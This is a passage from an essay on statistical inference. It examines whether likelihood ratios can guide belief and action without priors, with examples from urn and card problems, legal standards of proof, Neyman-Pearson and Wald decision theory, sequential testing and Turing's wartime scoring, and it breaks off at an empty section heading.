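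Tokhadze illustrates the fourth premise with a simplified version of Gandenberger's example. An urn holds ten tickets, numbered 0 to 9, and a machine selects anywhere from none to all of them. It may select at random, with a 50% chance for each ticket, or it may follow a fixed rule and select the same set every time. On the first run it selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8.

Each ticket is either in or out, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. The probability of this one is 1/1,024 if the machine selects at random, and 1 if it follows a fixed rule to select 0, 4, 6 and 8. The likelihood ratio is 1,024 in favour of the fixed rule. Yet nobody should conclude after a single run that the machine is following that rule, because any other set would have favoured a rule to select that set just as strongly.

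Raising the threshold doesn't help, because one can always add tickets. Ten tickets pass a threshold of 1,000, and twenty pass a threshold of a million, with a ratio of 1,048,576.

Some likelihoodists would exclude the tailored hypotheses. In a discussion below Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), Michael Lew objects that the law applies only to hypotheses from the same statistical model, and that "it had to happen" is never in the same model as an ordinary hypothesis. Another participant asks why one can't enlarge the model to include both. Lew answers that the enlarged model would have to define all its probabilities, and that a sure-thing hypothesis would be the only one in its model, leaving nothing to compare it with.

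The urn is a counterexample to that answer. In a model where every ticket has its own probability of selection, random selection sets all ten probabilities to 1/2, and the tailored rule sets four to 1 and six to 0. Both are fully defined points in the same ten-parameter model. A statistician could prefer a smaller model with a single probability for all the tickets, but would need a reason.

Mayo reports a blunter suggestion, made at a conference session where Gandenberger spoke, that people should not propose implausible hypotheses of this sort. But leaving a hypothesis off the list because it is implausible has the same effect as giving it a prior probability of zero. It is also too strict, because we would want the hypothesis back if the machine selected 0, 4, 6 and 8 on five runs in a row.

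### Letting the threshold vary

Tokhadze accepts that the urn example refutes a single threshold for all pairs of hypotheses, but sees no reason for likelihoodists to want one. They can instead hold that for each pair, some ratio would be enough. In the urn example, any threshold between 1,024 and 2²⁰ (about a million) gives sensible results. The first run then leaves the matter open. The second run refutes the fixed rule if it produces a different set, but if it produces the same set, the ratio rises to 2²⁰ and passes the threshold.

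This weaker principle is hard to deny. As Tokhadze notes, it follows from Bayes' theorem for any two mutually exclusive hypotheses with prior probabilities above zero, since a large enough likelihood ratio will outweigh any prior odds. But the principle gives no guidance by itself, because it doesn't specify the threshold for a given pair. Tokhadze says the threshold depends on the ratio of the priors. If one judges the prior odds of A against B to be c, the likelihood ratio must exceed 1/c before one believes A over B.

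To judge this ratio, Tokhadze would compare the two theories' predictive accuracy, simplicity, explanatory scope and fruitfulness. The trolley experiments were a favourable case. An unfavourable one is the question of why the constants of physics have values that permit life. One hypothesis is that God chose them, and the other is that there are very many universes and most of the possible values occur somewhere. If both make the observation about equally probable, which one is better supported depends entirely on the prior ratio, and people disagree about that. Some philosophers find a multiverse stranger than a universe with God in it, while most people who don't believe in God think the reverse.

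Tokhadze's threshold is a prior ratio in another form. Anyone who demands a likelihood ratio above 1,024 before believing the fixed rule over random selection acts exactly like someone who starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 against the fixed rule. One gets these odds by giving half the prior probability to random selection and dividing the other half equally among the 1,024 possible fixed rules. A likelihoodist who claims only to have counted the rivals and demanded a ratio higher than the count is still applying the principle of indifference, and the count still depends on how finely one divides the possibilities.

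Still, the ratios between priors contain less information than the priors themselves when the list of hypotheses is incomplete. A patient is either sick or healthy, so prior odds of 1 to 9,999 fix the prior probability of disease at 1/10,000. But if there are three known theories of quantum gravity and an unknown number that nobody has thought of, the ratios among the three don't determine how probable any of them is. A physicist can therefore judge one theory twice as probable as another without guessing the probability that all three are false.

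Knowing the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities is useful for comparing theories, but less useful for choosing acts. Suppose A is twice as probable as B after the data. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, an act that does well under A may be a good choice. If they are 0.02 and 0.01, what happens under the hypotheses that share the remaining 97% matters far more, and the ratio gives no information about that. The ratio and the losses together settle the choice only if the acts have the same results under every hypothesis other than A and B.

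Tokhadze argues that likelihoodists can guide belief without subjective priors, and the argument succeeds in cases like the trolley experiments. It doesn't refute Gandenberger, who denied that likelihoods could guide belief or action without any appeal to priors. Some of the strongest defenders of the likelihood principle shared this view. Berger and Wolpert (1988) argue that Bayesian methods are the right way to put the principle into practice.

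### Answering only the question about evidence

A likelihoodist can also challenge the first premise of Gandenberger's argument by saying that a measure of evidence is worth having even if it never tells anyone what to believe. Elliott Sober takes this position. He writes that where the priors lack empirical support, "you should change the subject" from what to believe to what the evidence supports. In *The probabilistic turn*, Sober contrasts an objective justification for a probability, which might rest on frequency data or on an empirically justified theory, with a report of how certain someone feels.

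In Gandenberger's terms, Sober gives up direct guidance for belief or action, which is one of three things that people want from a method. They also want it to respect what the data mean as evidence and to use only inputs that have a basis in evidence. Gandenberger argues that likelihoodist methods fail to give direct guidance. He also argues that standard frequentist methods, such as significance tests, fail to respect what the data mean as evidence, and that Bayesian methods use inputs that lack a basis in evidence.

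Sober's position is consistent, and it resolves the trick deck problem, because the ratio of 52 measures the strength of the evidence and nobody has to act on it. But it abandons the comparative rule as a rule for decisions. Tokhadze objects that scientific theories could then rarely guide belief. The difficulty is greater for action, which can't be suspended the way judgement about a theory can. A government that waits for a well-grounded prior before it responds to a climate forecast has still made a choice, and the delay may bring losses.

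Mayo thinks that Sober and Royall concede too little. In her view, the trick deck shows that the likelihood ratio fails as a measure of evidence, because it does not reflect how easily the method would have produced the same result in error. Even if the deck is normal, a search for the best-fitting trick deck will always find one with a likelihood ratio of 52, so the search does not test whether the deck is normal. She has three objections to leaving the problem to the priors.

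A hypothesis's prior probability doesn't reflect how someone arrived at the hypothesis. Suppose Clara writes down "every card in the deck is the ace of diamonds" before a card is drawn, and Dan thinks of the same hypothesis after seeing that the card is the ace of diamonds. The likelihood ratio against a normal deck is 52 for both. But if the deck is normal, Clara's method had only a 1 in 52 chance of producing a ratio in favour of her trick deck, while Dan's was certain to produce one in favour of his.

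Her next objection is that explanations found after the fact are often very convincing, so people may not assign them a low prior when one is needed. She cites the physician Ben Goldacre's complaint that medical journals still publish trials in which researchers changed the reported outcome after seeing the data, and that some journals defend this by appealing to their own good judgement. The people who would have to supply the sceptical prior are also the most likely to favour the hypothesis. Finally, she argues that relying on a low prior misidentifies the fault, which lies in the test and would remain even if the hypothesis were plausible.

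A Bayesian can partly account for the difference between Clara's case and Dan's. If Clara named the card in advance, she may have known something about the deck, so her prediction is itself data and can raise the probability of a trick. If she picked the card at random, the Bayesian will treat the two cases alike, while Mayo will still treat them differently.

Mayo's point can be used as an objection to the comparative rule regardless of who is right about evidence. Royall's defence was that error rates matter for deciding what to do but have no bearing on what the data are evidence for. Anyone who accepts that defence has a reason to check the error rate of any rule for action. With the tailored hypotheses on the list, the comparative rule's error rate is 100% when the deck is normal. If only one rival is named in advance, the rate is 1 in 52. Each further trick deck on the list adds another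 1 in 52, so the rate reaches 100% when all 52 are included.

### Standards of proof in court

Courts have to decide, often without any acceptable prior, and they usually hear two competing accounts of what happened. In an ordinary civil case in the United States, the plaintiff must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence. The usual reading is that the claim must be more probable than not, given the evidence. Sullivan (2019), in *A Likelihood Story*, proposes instead that the court compare how well the two accounts predict the evidence. Each standard of proof then corresponds to a threshold k on the likelihood ratio:

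| Standard of proof | Threshold k |
| --- | --- |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | between 1 and 10 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 10 or more |

With k at 1, the civil standard is the comparative rule.

Sullivan explains the idea with two cups of six marbles each. One holds five white and one red, and the other holds five red and one white. Someone deliberately chooses a cup, and you draw a white marble from it. Most people guess that it came from the mostly white cup, because that cup was five times as likely to produce a white marble. They don't ask for the prior probability that the person would choose that cup, and Sullivan argues that such a probability makes little sense because the choice, like a crime or a breach of contract, was a conscious act.

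The case for leaving out priors in court is partly moral. Sullivan begins with the oral argument in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado*, a Supreme Court case about a juror's racial bias. During the argument, the justices imagined jurors who reason from a defendant's religion or from the belief that women drive badly. If jurors decide by posterior probability, such beliefs affect the verdict through the prior. Suppose a juror starts with odds of 2 to 1 that a woman driver was at fault, but even odds for a man. The juror will then find the woman liable even if the evidence favours her account by a factor of 1.9, but would clear a man on the same evidence.

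Edward Cheng's *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013) also replaces the fixed probability threshold of one half with a comparison. Sullivan classes it as a probability theory because Cheng compares the posterior probabilities of the two sides' stories. But if the court gives both stories equal prior probabilities, the posterior ratio equals the likelihood ratio and the two proposals agree.

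Comparing whole stories avoids a known problem with the usual reading. Suppose a plaintiff must prove both that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, and each has an independent probability of 0.7. Each part is more probable than not, but the probability of both is only 0.49. The plaintiff's story is still well ahead of each rival story: 0.21 for a careless driver who didn't cause the injury, 0.21 for a careful driver who did, and 0.09 for neither. The drawback is that the plaintiff wins with a story that is slightly more likely to be false than true.

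In a much-discussed problem about statistical evidence, a bus injures someone at night. The victim can't identify it, but can prove that the Blue Bus Company owns 80% of the buses in town. If the standard is a probability above one half, the company should pay. Most people, and most courts, think this evidence isn't enough.

Comparing the likelihoods explains why. The company would own 80% of the buses whether or not one of them caused this accident, so the evidence is equally probable on both accounts and the likelihood ratio is 1, which doesn't favour the plaintiff. The 80% belongs in the prior odds, which would be 4 to 1 against the company, but the court leaves them out. If a witness who is right 60% of the time says that the bus was blue, the ratio rises to 1.5 and the plaintiff wins.

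So the omission that made the rule fail in the clinic produces the verdict that most people want in court. But it also leads to more errors. Over 1,000 such accidents without witnesses, never holding the company liable would be wrong 800 times, compared with 200 times for always holding it liable. Relying on a witness can also mislead the court. Suppose Blue owns only 10% of the buses. Of 1,000 accidents, its buses cause 100, and the witness correctly says "blue" in 60 of them. The witness also says "blue" in 360 of the other 900. A court that followed the comparison would hold Blue liable 420 times and be wrong in six out of seven of those cases.

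A person who accepts these errors must have some aim besides getting the most verdicts right. That aim might be fairness to the defendant, which is not Sober's reason for avoiding priors. He objects to priors that lack empirical support, but the 80% could come from a perfect count of the town's buses.

Higher thresholds don't prevent criminal convictions based on statistics alone either. Suppose a burglar leaves blood of a type that one person in 20 has, and the defendant has it. The match is certain if the defendant is guilty and has a probability of 1/20 if not, so the likelihood ratio is 20. A court that set its threshold for reasonable doubt at 10 could convict on this evidence alone, although 5,000 people in a town of 100,000 would match. The same problem arises at a higher threshold if the blood type is rarer and the town is larger.

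The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo agree that proof is comparative but reject the use of numbers. On their account, which they call relative plausibility, judges and jurors ask which side offers the better explanation of the evidence as a whole. As Sullivan notes, they describe different reasoning for the criminal standard. The jury asks whether there is a plausible explanation of guilt and no plausible explanation of innocence, rather than applying a higher threshold. In the bus case, the company's share of the buses doesn't help explain how this accident happened, so it gives the plaintiff's explanation no advantage.

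Allen and Pardo also object that figures like the 80% depend on the group one counts. Suppose the town has 80 blue buses and 20 red ones, but only 8 of the blue buses and 10 of the red ones use the street where the accident happened. Then fewer than half of the buses on that street are blue. The likelihood ratio also depends on how the court treats the location. If the court treats it as evidence, it favours red by a factor of 5, because half of the red buses use that street and only a tenth of the blue ones do. If the court treats it as background and counts only the buses on that street, the ratio is 1. A likelihood theory needs some principle for separating evidence from background, and the law of likelihood doesn't include one.

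Under relative plausibility, jurors can reject tailored stories. A defendant can always suggest that an unknown enemy planted every piece of evidence exactly as the police found it. That story gives the evidence a probability of 1, so no other account can have a higher likelihood, and a court that compared likelihoods alone could never convict. Jurors dismiss the story because it is implausible. Since it explains the evidence perfectly, their reason must be that such enemies are rare, which is a judgement about the story's prior probability.

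## Acting when the evidence passes a threshold

A court that convicts at a likelihood ratio of 10 needs a reason to choose 10 over 5 or 500. Anyone who has a prior and can state the losses can calculate the threshold by minimising expected loss. Running that calculation in reverse shows someone with no prior which prior would justify the threshold they use.

### The threshold that minimises expected loss

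Take two simple hypotheses, A and B, and two acts, one of which is best if A is true and the other if B is true. Write m for the regret of a miss (acting on B when A is true) and f for the regret of a false alarm (acting on A when B is true). Given data E, acting on A has the lower expected loss if

P(B|E) × f < P(A|E) × m.

In other words, the posterior odds P(A|E)/P(B|E) must exceed f/m. Since the posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds, one should act on A when

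P(E|A) / P(E|B) > (f/m) × P(B)/P(A).

The right-hand side is the ratio of the losses times the prior odds against A. It doesn't depend on the data, so it can be used as r in the threshold rule.

In the medical example, the prior odds against disease are 9,999 to 1, and treating a healthy person does 1 unit of harm. The likelihood ratio is 19 for a positive result and 1/19, or about 0.05, for a negative one.

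| Harm of leaving a sick person untreated | Threshold | After a positive result | After a negative result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| 100 | 100 | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| 1,000 | 10 | Treat | Do not treat |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | Treat | Treat |

A ratio of 19 therefore justifies treatment only if missing the disease is more than about 526 times as bad as a needless treatment. Treatment is justified if missing the disease is 1,000 times as bad, but not if it is 100 times as bad.

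Conversely, if a doctor treats once the ratio reaches r, the prior odds against disease that would justify this threshold are r × m/f. A doctor who treats at a ratio of 8 and thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm acts as if the prior odds against disease were 80 to 1.

This exposes a fault in using one threshold for every problem. Suppose the same doctor can also treat the disease with an operation, which works as well as the drug but does 50 units of harm to a healthy patient. A threshold of 8 for operating would be right only if the odds against disease were 1.6 to 1. But the patient's prior chance of being sick can't be 1% when the doctor considers the drug and 38% when the doctor considers the operation. If the odds are 80 to 1 in both cases, the threshold for operating should be 400. A doctor who demands a ratio of 8 before prescribing a cream and 1,000 before operating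 on the same disease is consistent if the two treatments work equally well and a needless operation does 125 times as much harm as needless cream.

But a prior can be inferred from a threshold only if the losses are known. A threshold of 8 fits prior odds of 8 to 1 against A if the losses are equal, and odds of 8,000 to 1 if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The objection that a threshold hides a prior is therefore strong in medicine, where doctors can roughly compare the harms. It is weaker when someone is deciding whether to accept a theory, because they may have no losses to state. Someone who accepts a range of priors will also have a range of thresholds.

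### What Neyman, Pearson and Wald proved

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson arrived at thresholds on the likelihood ratio in 1933 without using priors. They judged a test by its two error probabilities: α, the probability of acting on A when B is true, and β, the probability of acting on B when A is true. In a significance test of B, α is the significance level.

Their lemma concerns two simple hypotheses. For any threshold r, one can act on A if the likelihood ratio for A is above r and on B if it is below r. No other test with an α as low has a lower β. If the ratio is exactly r, one can choose at random, with whatever probability brings α to the desired value.

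The proof resembles packing a bag with a weight limit. Choosing to act on A when the result is x adds P(x|B) to α and subtracts P(x|A) from β. The results with the highest ratio P(x|A)/P(x|B) reduce β the most per unit of α, so one should include them first and stop when α reaches its limit.

The lemma doesn't determine r. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, gives an example in which the best tests include three with error probabilities (α, β) of (0.01, 0.05), (0.02, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.01). He notes that nothing in the theory favours one of these over another, though anyone who runs a test has to choose. A researcher who always sets α at 0.05 accepts whatever r results. In Rohde's examples, the best test rejected a hypothesis that the data favoured by a factor of 10 in one case and 729 in another, so r was at most 1/10 and 1/729 respectively.

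Abraham Wald extended the theory to any number of acts and hypotheses in the 1940s. He considered plans that assign an act to every possible set of data. The risk of a plan under a hypothesis is its expected loss if that hypothesis is true. A plan is admissible if no other plan has equal or lower risk under every hypothesis and strictly lower risk under at least one.

Wald's complete class theorem shows that if the list of hypotheses is finite, then under mild technical conditions every admissible plan minimises expected loss for at least one prior. Conversely, if a prior gives every hypothesis nonzero probability, any plan that minimises expected loss for that prior is admissible.

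With two hypotheses, a graph shows why. Each plan is a point whose horizontal position is its risk if B is true and whose vertical position is its risk if A is true. Choosing between two plans at random can produce any point on the line between them, so the available points form a convex region. The admissible plans lie on its lower left edge. Through any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The line's slope gives the relative weights of the two risks, and those weights are a prior.

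The theorem proves that someone with an admissible plan behaves as if they had a prior, but they may not believe that prior, and more than one often fits the plan. Suppose a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and a doctor treats exactly the patients who test positive. This policy minimises expected loss for any prior probability of disease between about 0.5% and 66%. The doctor may hold some probability in that range, or may have no opinion and be following the hospital's instructions.

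The theorem also implies that, for two simple hypotheses and a single experiment, every threshold r above zero gives an admissible plan, so no other plan dominates it. This is weak support for the threshold rule, since treating nobody and treating everybody are admissible too. One has to look at more than one decision to find a fault in a threshold.

### Sampling until the evidence is strong enough

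The threshold rule needs a default for when the evidence is too weak, and often the natural one is to collect more data. Wald developed this version during the Second World War. To use his sequential test, one

1. fixes an upper bound above 1 and a lower bound below 1;
2. recalculates the likelihood ratio for A against B after every observation;
3. acts on A if the ratio reaches the upper bound, acts on B if it reaches the lower bound, and otherwise takes another observation.

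For error probabilities α and β, the bounds are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). If both probabilities are 5%, these come to 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.

The upper bound holds because every series of observations that ends at a ratio of 19 or more is at least 19 times as probable under A as under B. The probability of acting on A is the sum of the probabilities of all such series, so it is also at least 19 times as high if A is true as if B is true. It can't be more than 1 if A is true, so it is at most 1/19 if B is true. Lindley (1977), in *The Distinction between Inference and Decision*, uses the same reasoning to show that the probability of data favouring a false hypothesis over a true one by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. The hypothesis of a trick deck, if named in advance, reaches this limit exactly. According to *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022), e-values extend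 the guarantee even to losses decided after the data are in.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 3/4 or 1/4. Each toss multiplies or divides the likelihood ratio by 3. With bounds of 19 and 1/19, the test ends when heads or tails leads by three, at a ratio of 27 or 1/27. Because 27 exceeds 19, both error rates are 3.6% instead of 5%. The test takes 5.6 tosses on average, while a test of fixed length needs 9 to keep both error rates below 5%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low takes fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Their proof uses a prior, but only as a mathematical device.

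The bounds limit how often one acts wrongly when a given hypothesis is true, but not what share of one's actions are wrong. If a doctor treats people for a rare disease after one positive test, with a likelihood ratio of 19, only 5% of healthy people tested are treated, but nearly everyone treated is healthy.

A ratio of 19 is also much stronger evidence than a result that just reaches the 5% significance level. Pratt (1977), in *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'*, calculates this for two normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread. A result with a p-value of 0.05 favours the rival hypothesis by a factor of at most 3.87, and a factor of 19 requires a p-value of 0.0076 or lower.

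Alan Turing had already used a running score of this kind at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where I. J. Good became his statistical assistant in 1941. Turing measured evidence in bans, where one ban multiplies the odds by 10 and a deciban is a tenth of a ban. The codebreakers wanted to know whether two Enigma messages, when lined up, had passed through the machine at the same settings. If they had, letters in the same position matched about 1 time in 17, and otherwise about 1 time in 26. Each match therefore scored 1.8 decibans in favour of the alignment, and each mismatch scored about 0.09 against it. An overlap of 100 letters with 10 matches scored about 10 decibans in total, which multiplied the odds in favour of the alignment by about 10.

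Turing used priors in a wartime paper that the British government released in 2012, multiplying the prior odds by the factor from the evidence. If 50 alignments are equally probable at the start, the odds against any one of them are 49 to 1, or about 17 decibans. A score of 10 decibans for an alignment reduces the odds against it to about 5 to 1.

### One threshold for every experiment

Most users of statistical tests keep the significance level constant and let the threshold on the likelihood ratio vary from one experiment to the next. In *Hypothesis Testing, "Dutch Book" Arguments, and Risk*, Malinsky (2015) argues that this practice conflicts with a principle these users already accept, that lower error probabilities are preferable.

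Suppose a quantity is either 0 (hypothesis B) or 1 (hypothesis A), and each measurement of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory takes one measurement in a pilot study and 16 in the main study, and acts on the result of each. It could use a significance level of 5% in both studies, or it could act on A in each study if that study's likelihood ratio is at least 2.5.

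| | α, 1 measurement | β, 1 measurement | α, 16 measurements | β, 16 measurements | Average α | Average β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significance level of 5% | 5.0% | 74.1% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 5.0% | 37.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of 2.5 | 7.8% | 66.1% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 35.0% |

With a constant likelihood ratio, the laboratory makes fewer errors on average than with a constant significance level, whichever hypothesis is true. In the main study, α could be much lower with only a small increase in β, and the pilot could then use a higher α to reduce its own β. A 5% significance level puts the likelihood ratio cutoff at 3.1 in the pilot and 0.24 in the main study, so in the main study the laboratory sometimes acts on A when the data favour B by a factor of 4.

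The mismatch grows with the sample size. With 100 measurements, an average of 0.1645 is just significant at the 5% level, so the laboratory acts as if the quantity were 1, although the data favour 0 by a factor of about 370 trillion. A related conflict arises when the rival hypothesis is composite. Lindley (1957), in *A Statistical Paradox*, showed that a test can reject a hypothesis at the 5% level when its posterior probability is as high as 95%, even if its prior probability was quite small.

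In 1955, Lindley and the American statistician Leonard Savage found a general argument that covers such cases. It concerns someone who chooses between tests before seeing the data and cares only about α and β. Each test is then a point (α, β) in a square. Birnbaum sets out two assumptions:

1. The person is indifferent between some two different points, P and P′.
2. If so, mixing in a third test makes no difference. For any test R and any probability k, the person is also indifferent between using P with probability k and otherwise R, and using P′ with probability k and otherwise R.

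It follows that the person's indifference curves, which join points they consider equally good, are parallel straight lines. Mixing P and P′ with the same test R moves both points the same fraction of the way towards R, so the line between the new points is parallel to the line between the old ones. Letting R be P shows that the points between P and P′ are equally good as well. Varying R and k covers the whole square with parallel lines.

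Suppose a researcher is indifferent between (0.01, 0.30) and (0.05, 0.10). Moving from the first to the second raises α by 0.04 and lowers β by 0.20, so the researcher will accept one more point of α for five fewer points of β. If the lines are parallel, this exchange rate is 5 everywhere in the square. In any experiment, the Neyman–Pearson tests form a curve whose slope at each point equals the likelihood ratio at that test's cutoff. The researcher's best test is where this curve touches one of the lines, so in every experiment the researcher acts on A once the likelihood ratio reaches 5. Someone whose prior and losses make (f/m) × P(B)/P(A) equal 5 would make the same choices. Savage concluded that such a person is "a Bayesian, whether you thought you wanted to be or not".

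A constant likelihood ratio passes this test of coherence, but a constant significance level fails it because the trade-off between α and β changes with the sample size. In the example, the laboratory accepts an extra 3.1 points of β to avoid one point of α in the pilot study, but only 0.24 in the main study.

The argument applies to repeated decisions about the same two hypotheses with the same losses. If the pilot and the main study concern different quantities, the likelihood ratio of 2.5 no longer does better in every case. For example, if B is true in the pilot and A in the main study, the expected number of errors over the two studies is 0.059 with the constant significance level and 0.117 with the constant likelihood ratio. Thresholds may vary between unrelated questions because the priors may vary too, so the argument is compatible with Tokhadze's proposal to set the threshold separately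 for each pair of hypotheses.

Several statisticians have kept significance tests but made the level depend on the sample size. I. J. Good recommended requiring a lower p-value for larger samples, and suggested multiplying the p-value by the square root of n/100, where n is the sample size. A p-value of 0.01 from 10,000 observations then counts as 0.1. *Blending Bayesian and Classical Tools to Define Optimal Sample-Size-Dependent Significance Levels* (2019) proposes minimising a weighted sum of the type I and type II error probabilities, α and β. For two simple hypotheses, this is equivalent to using a constant threshold on the likelihood ratio.

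The discussion of Good's advice in *P-values overstate the evidence against the null* (2014) instead favours keeping the same significance level and considering the sample size when interpreting the result. A significant result from a very large sample then indicates only a small departure from the hypothesis. This helps a reader who wants to know how large an effect is, but not the laboratory, which has to act as if the quantity were either 0 or 1.

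### Measuring the sure loss

Critics of a constant significance level can also express the fault as a set of bets. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane wanted to distinguish slightly incoherent practices from grossly incoherent ones. They divide the sure loss by the escrow, the amount a person has to set aside to cover the bets, because the loss alone doubles when every stake is doubled. They call the result a rate of incoherence. *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing* (2002), by the same authors, applies this measure to tests of one simple hypothesis against another.

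The bets come from preferences between tests. Suppose both errors have a loss of 1, and the laboratory with one measurement refuses to raise α slightly above 5%. It avoids a small extra risk if B is true but gives up a reduction in risk 3.1 times as large if A is true. Risking 3.1 units to win 1 if B is true is equivalent to paying 76 cents for a bet that returns $1 if B is true. With 16 measurements, the laboratory refuses to lower α slightly below 5%. By the same reasoning, it is then selling the same bet for only 19 cents.

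Together, these bets lose 56 cents whichever hypothesis is true. If the escrow for each bet is the most it could lose, the escrow is 76 cents for the bet the laboratory buys and 81 cents for the bet it sells. The rate of incoherence is then 0.56/1.56, or about 36%. Two bets of this kind can't have a rate above 50%, so this practice is closer to the worst case than to coherence. If the cutoffs were at the same likelihood ratio in both studies, the prices would be the same and the rate would be zero.

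Malinsky doesn't think a scientist who rejects Bayesian methods has to be persuaded by this result. The small changes in risk have to be multiplied by suitable numbers to become bets of equal size, and it is unclear what those numbers would represent in a laboratory. They can't be numbers of repetitions, because nobody learns anything from repeating a test on the same data, and a test can't be run 2.7 times. They could be the probabilities of choosing each of two tests by a coin toss, but statisticians disagree about how to evaluate tests chosen that way.

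Malinsky therefore recommends comparing combined errors, as in the table for the pilot and main studies, which involves no bets, priors or coin tosses. His main example is particle physics. Journals generally accept a claim to have observed a new particle only if the data reject the absence of the particle at "five sigma", a significance level of about 3 in 10 million. The two experiments that announced the Higgs boson in 2012 met this standard and went on collecting data for years. Malinsky argues that using the same level regardless of the amount of data is wasteful, and that physicists could do better without having to specify prior probabilities.

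He is right that they wouldn't have to believe in a prior. But they would still have to choose a threshold for the likelihood ratio, and the comparison of combined errors doesn't favour 2.5 over 25. Any justification for the number they choose will depend on how bad a false discovery is and how plausible the particle was beforehand.

### Tests as reports of evidence

In his 1977 paper, Allan Birnbaum defends standard statistical practice against Lindley and Savage by distinguishing two meanings of "decision". A lamp manufacturer who withholds a batch from the market decides *to* do something. A geneticist who rejects the hypothesis that two genes lie on different chromosomes decides *that* the evidence against it is strong, and may do no more than publish the result.

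Birnbaum would write the geneticist's finding as (reject B for A, α, β), so that the report includes the error probabilities. He reads (reject B for A, 0.06, 0.08) as strong evidence for A, and (reject B for A, 0, 0.2) as conclusive, since a test with an α of 0 never rejects B when B is true. He considers (reject B for A, 0.5, 0.5) worthless, since deciding by a coin toss would have the same error probabilities.

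On this reading, Birnbaum has a reason to violate the mixing assumption. Suppose a geneticist has strong evidence for the location of every gene in a system except one. Birnbaum would prefer a test with errors of (0.05, 0.05) to one with (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1), and would be indifferent between those two. The test with (0.05, 0.05) is certain to give strong evidence one way or the other, while each of the others may give only weak evidence. But tossing a fair coin to choose between (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) gives average errors of (0.05, 0.05), so the mixing assumption implies that he should be indifferent among all three. If the evidence for the other genes were conclusive, he would instead prefer either of the other two tests, because only a test with a zero error probability could complete the map with certainty.

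Lindley replies that small error probabilities don't guarantee strong evidence. Suppose a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if B is true, and anywhere between 0.9 and 1.9 if A is true. Rejecting B above 0.95 gives error probabilities of (0.05, 0.05). A measurement of 0.99 leads to rejection, but it is equally probable under A and B, so it isn't evidence for either. A measurement of 1.01 proves B false, yet Birnbaum's report would be the same for both measurements.

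Lindley's other example concerns Birnbaum's preferences:

| | Result 0 | Result 1 | Result 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability under B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probability under A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Rejecting B on either result 1 or result 2 gives error probabilities of (0.1, 0), and rejecting it only on result 2 gives (0, 0.1). Getting Birnbaum's preferred (0.05, 0.05) requires tossing a coin when result 1 occurs and rejecting B if it lands heads. The coin has nothing to do with either hypothesis, and result 1 is equally probable under both. Someone with Birnbaum's preferences would nevertheless think the toss improves the evidence.

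Pratt gives a less artificial case to show how much error probabilities can differ from the strength of the evidence. If the distributions are normal with the same spread, data that only just lead to Birnbaum's "strong" report of (0.06, 0.08) favour A by a factor of 1.25. For other pairs of hypotheses, data that just reach the cutoff could favour A by a factor of up to 15 or B by a factor of up to nearly 12. An experiment with low α and β is a good one to run, but its result can still be useless.

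He also argues that Birnbaum's defence gives up too much. Neyman and Pearson justified their tests by treating them as decisions and minimising the errors. If a test is not a decision, Lindley and Savage's argument no longer applies to it, but neither does that justification. Bayesian methods have other justifications, including the axioms for preference that Savage published in 1954.

Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, agrees with Birnbaum that the Lindley–Savage argument fails for evidence, but for a different reason. Smith argues that how convincing a result is never depended on α and β alone. Once a coin toss has selected the test with error probabilities (0, 0.1), a rejection of B is conclusive, and anyone who knows which test was used will treat it as conclusive. Birnbaum's objection to mixing tests disappears if the report includes that information. Lindley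 accepts that the Lindley–Savage argument is irrelevant here, because it depends on the assumption that error probabilities are the right way to judge a test.

Smith instead argues that reports of evidence should follow the likelihood ratio. He imagines a statistician, Stella, who has her own method for drawing conclusions and works on many similar problems, in which A is true about equally often. Suppose she concludes in favour of A from one kind of sample and in favour of B from another, although the likelihood ratio for A is higher for the second kind. Suppose also that she sees each kind of sample in 100 problems, and that A is true in 40 of the first hundred and 60 of the second. Stella is right 80 times out of 200. If she had swapped her conclusions, she would have been right 120 times. So if she wants her conclusions to agree with the facts, she should never draw the conclusion more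 favourable to A from the sample with the lower ratio.

This argument supports the form of the threshold rule but does not fix the threshold. Smith thinks the threshold has to come from the stakes. A grower who has good evidence that a fertiliser works on tomatoes still has to consider its price and the value of the extra crop. Smith normally assumes that the buses near his house run on time, but he allows an extra hour when a friend has a plane to catch. Another contribution to the exchange, *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities* (1977), proposes replacing the error probabilities in Birnbaum's reports with expected losses, which would make the reports depend on the stakes as well.

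Even if Birnbaum is right about evidence, his reply doesn't defend a constant significance level as a rule for action. He grants that the mixing assumption is plausible for decisions like the lamp manufacturer's. In his example of such a rule, the manufacturer sells a batch if a sample of 25 lamps contains fewer than three defective ones. The manufacturer then withholds about 8% of batches in which 4% of the lamps are defective, and sells about 54% of batches in which 10% are. Whether the manufacturer should accept those errors depends on what returned lamps cost and how often bad batches are produced.

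## Thresholds that limit expected loss whatever the prior

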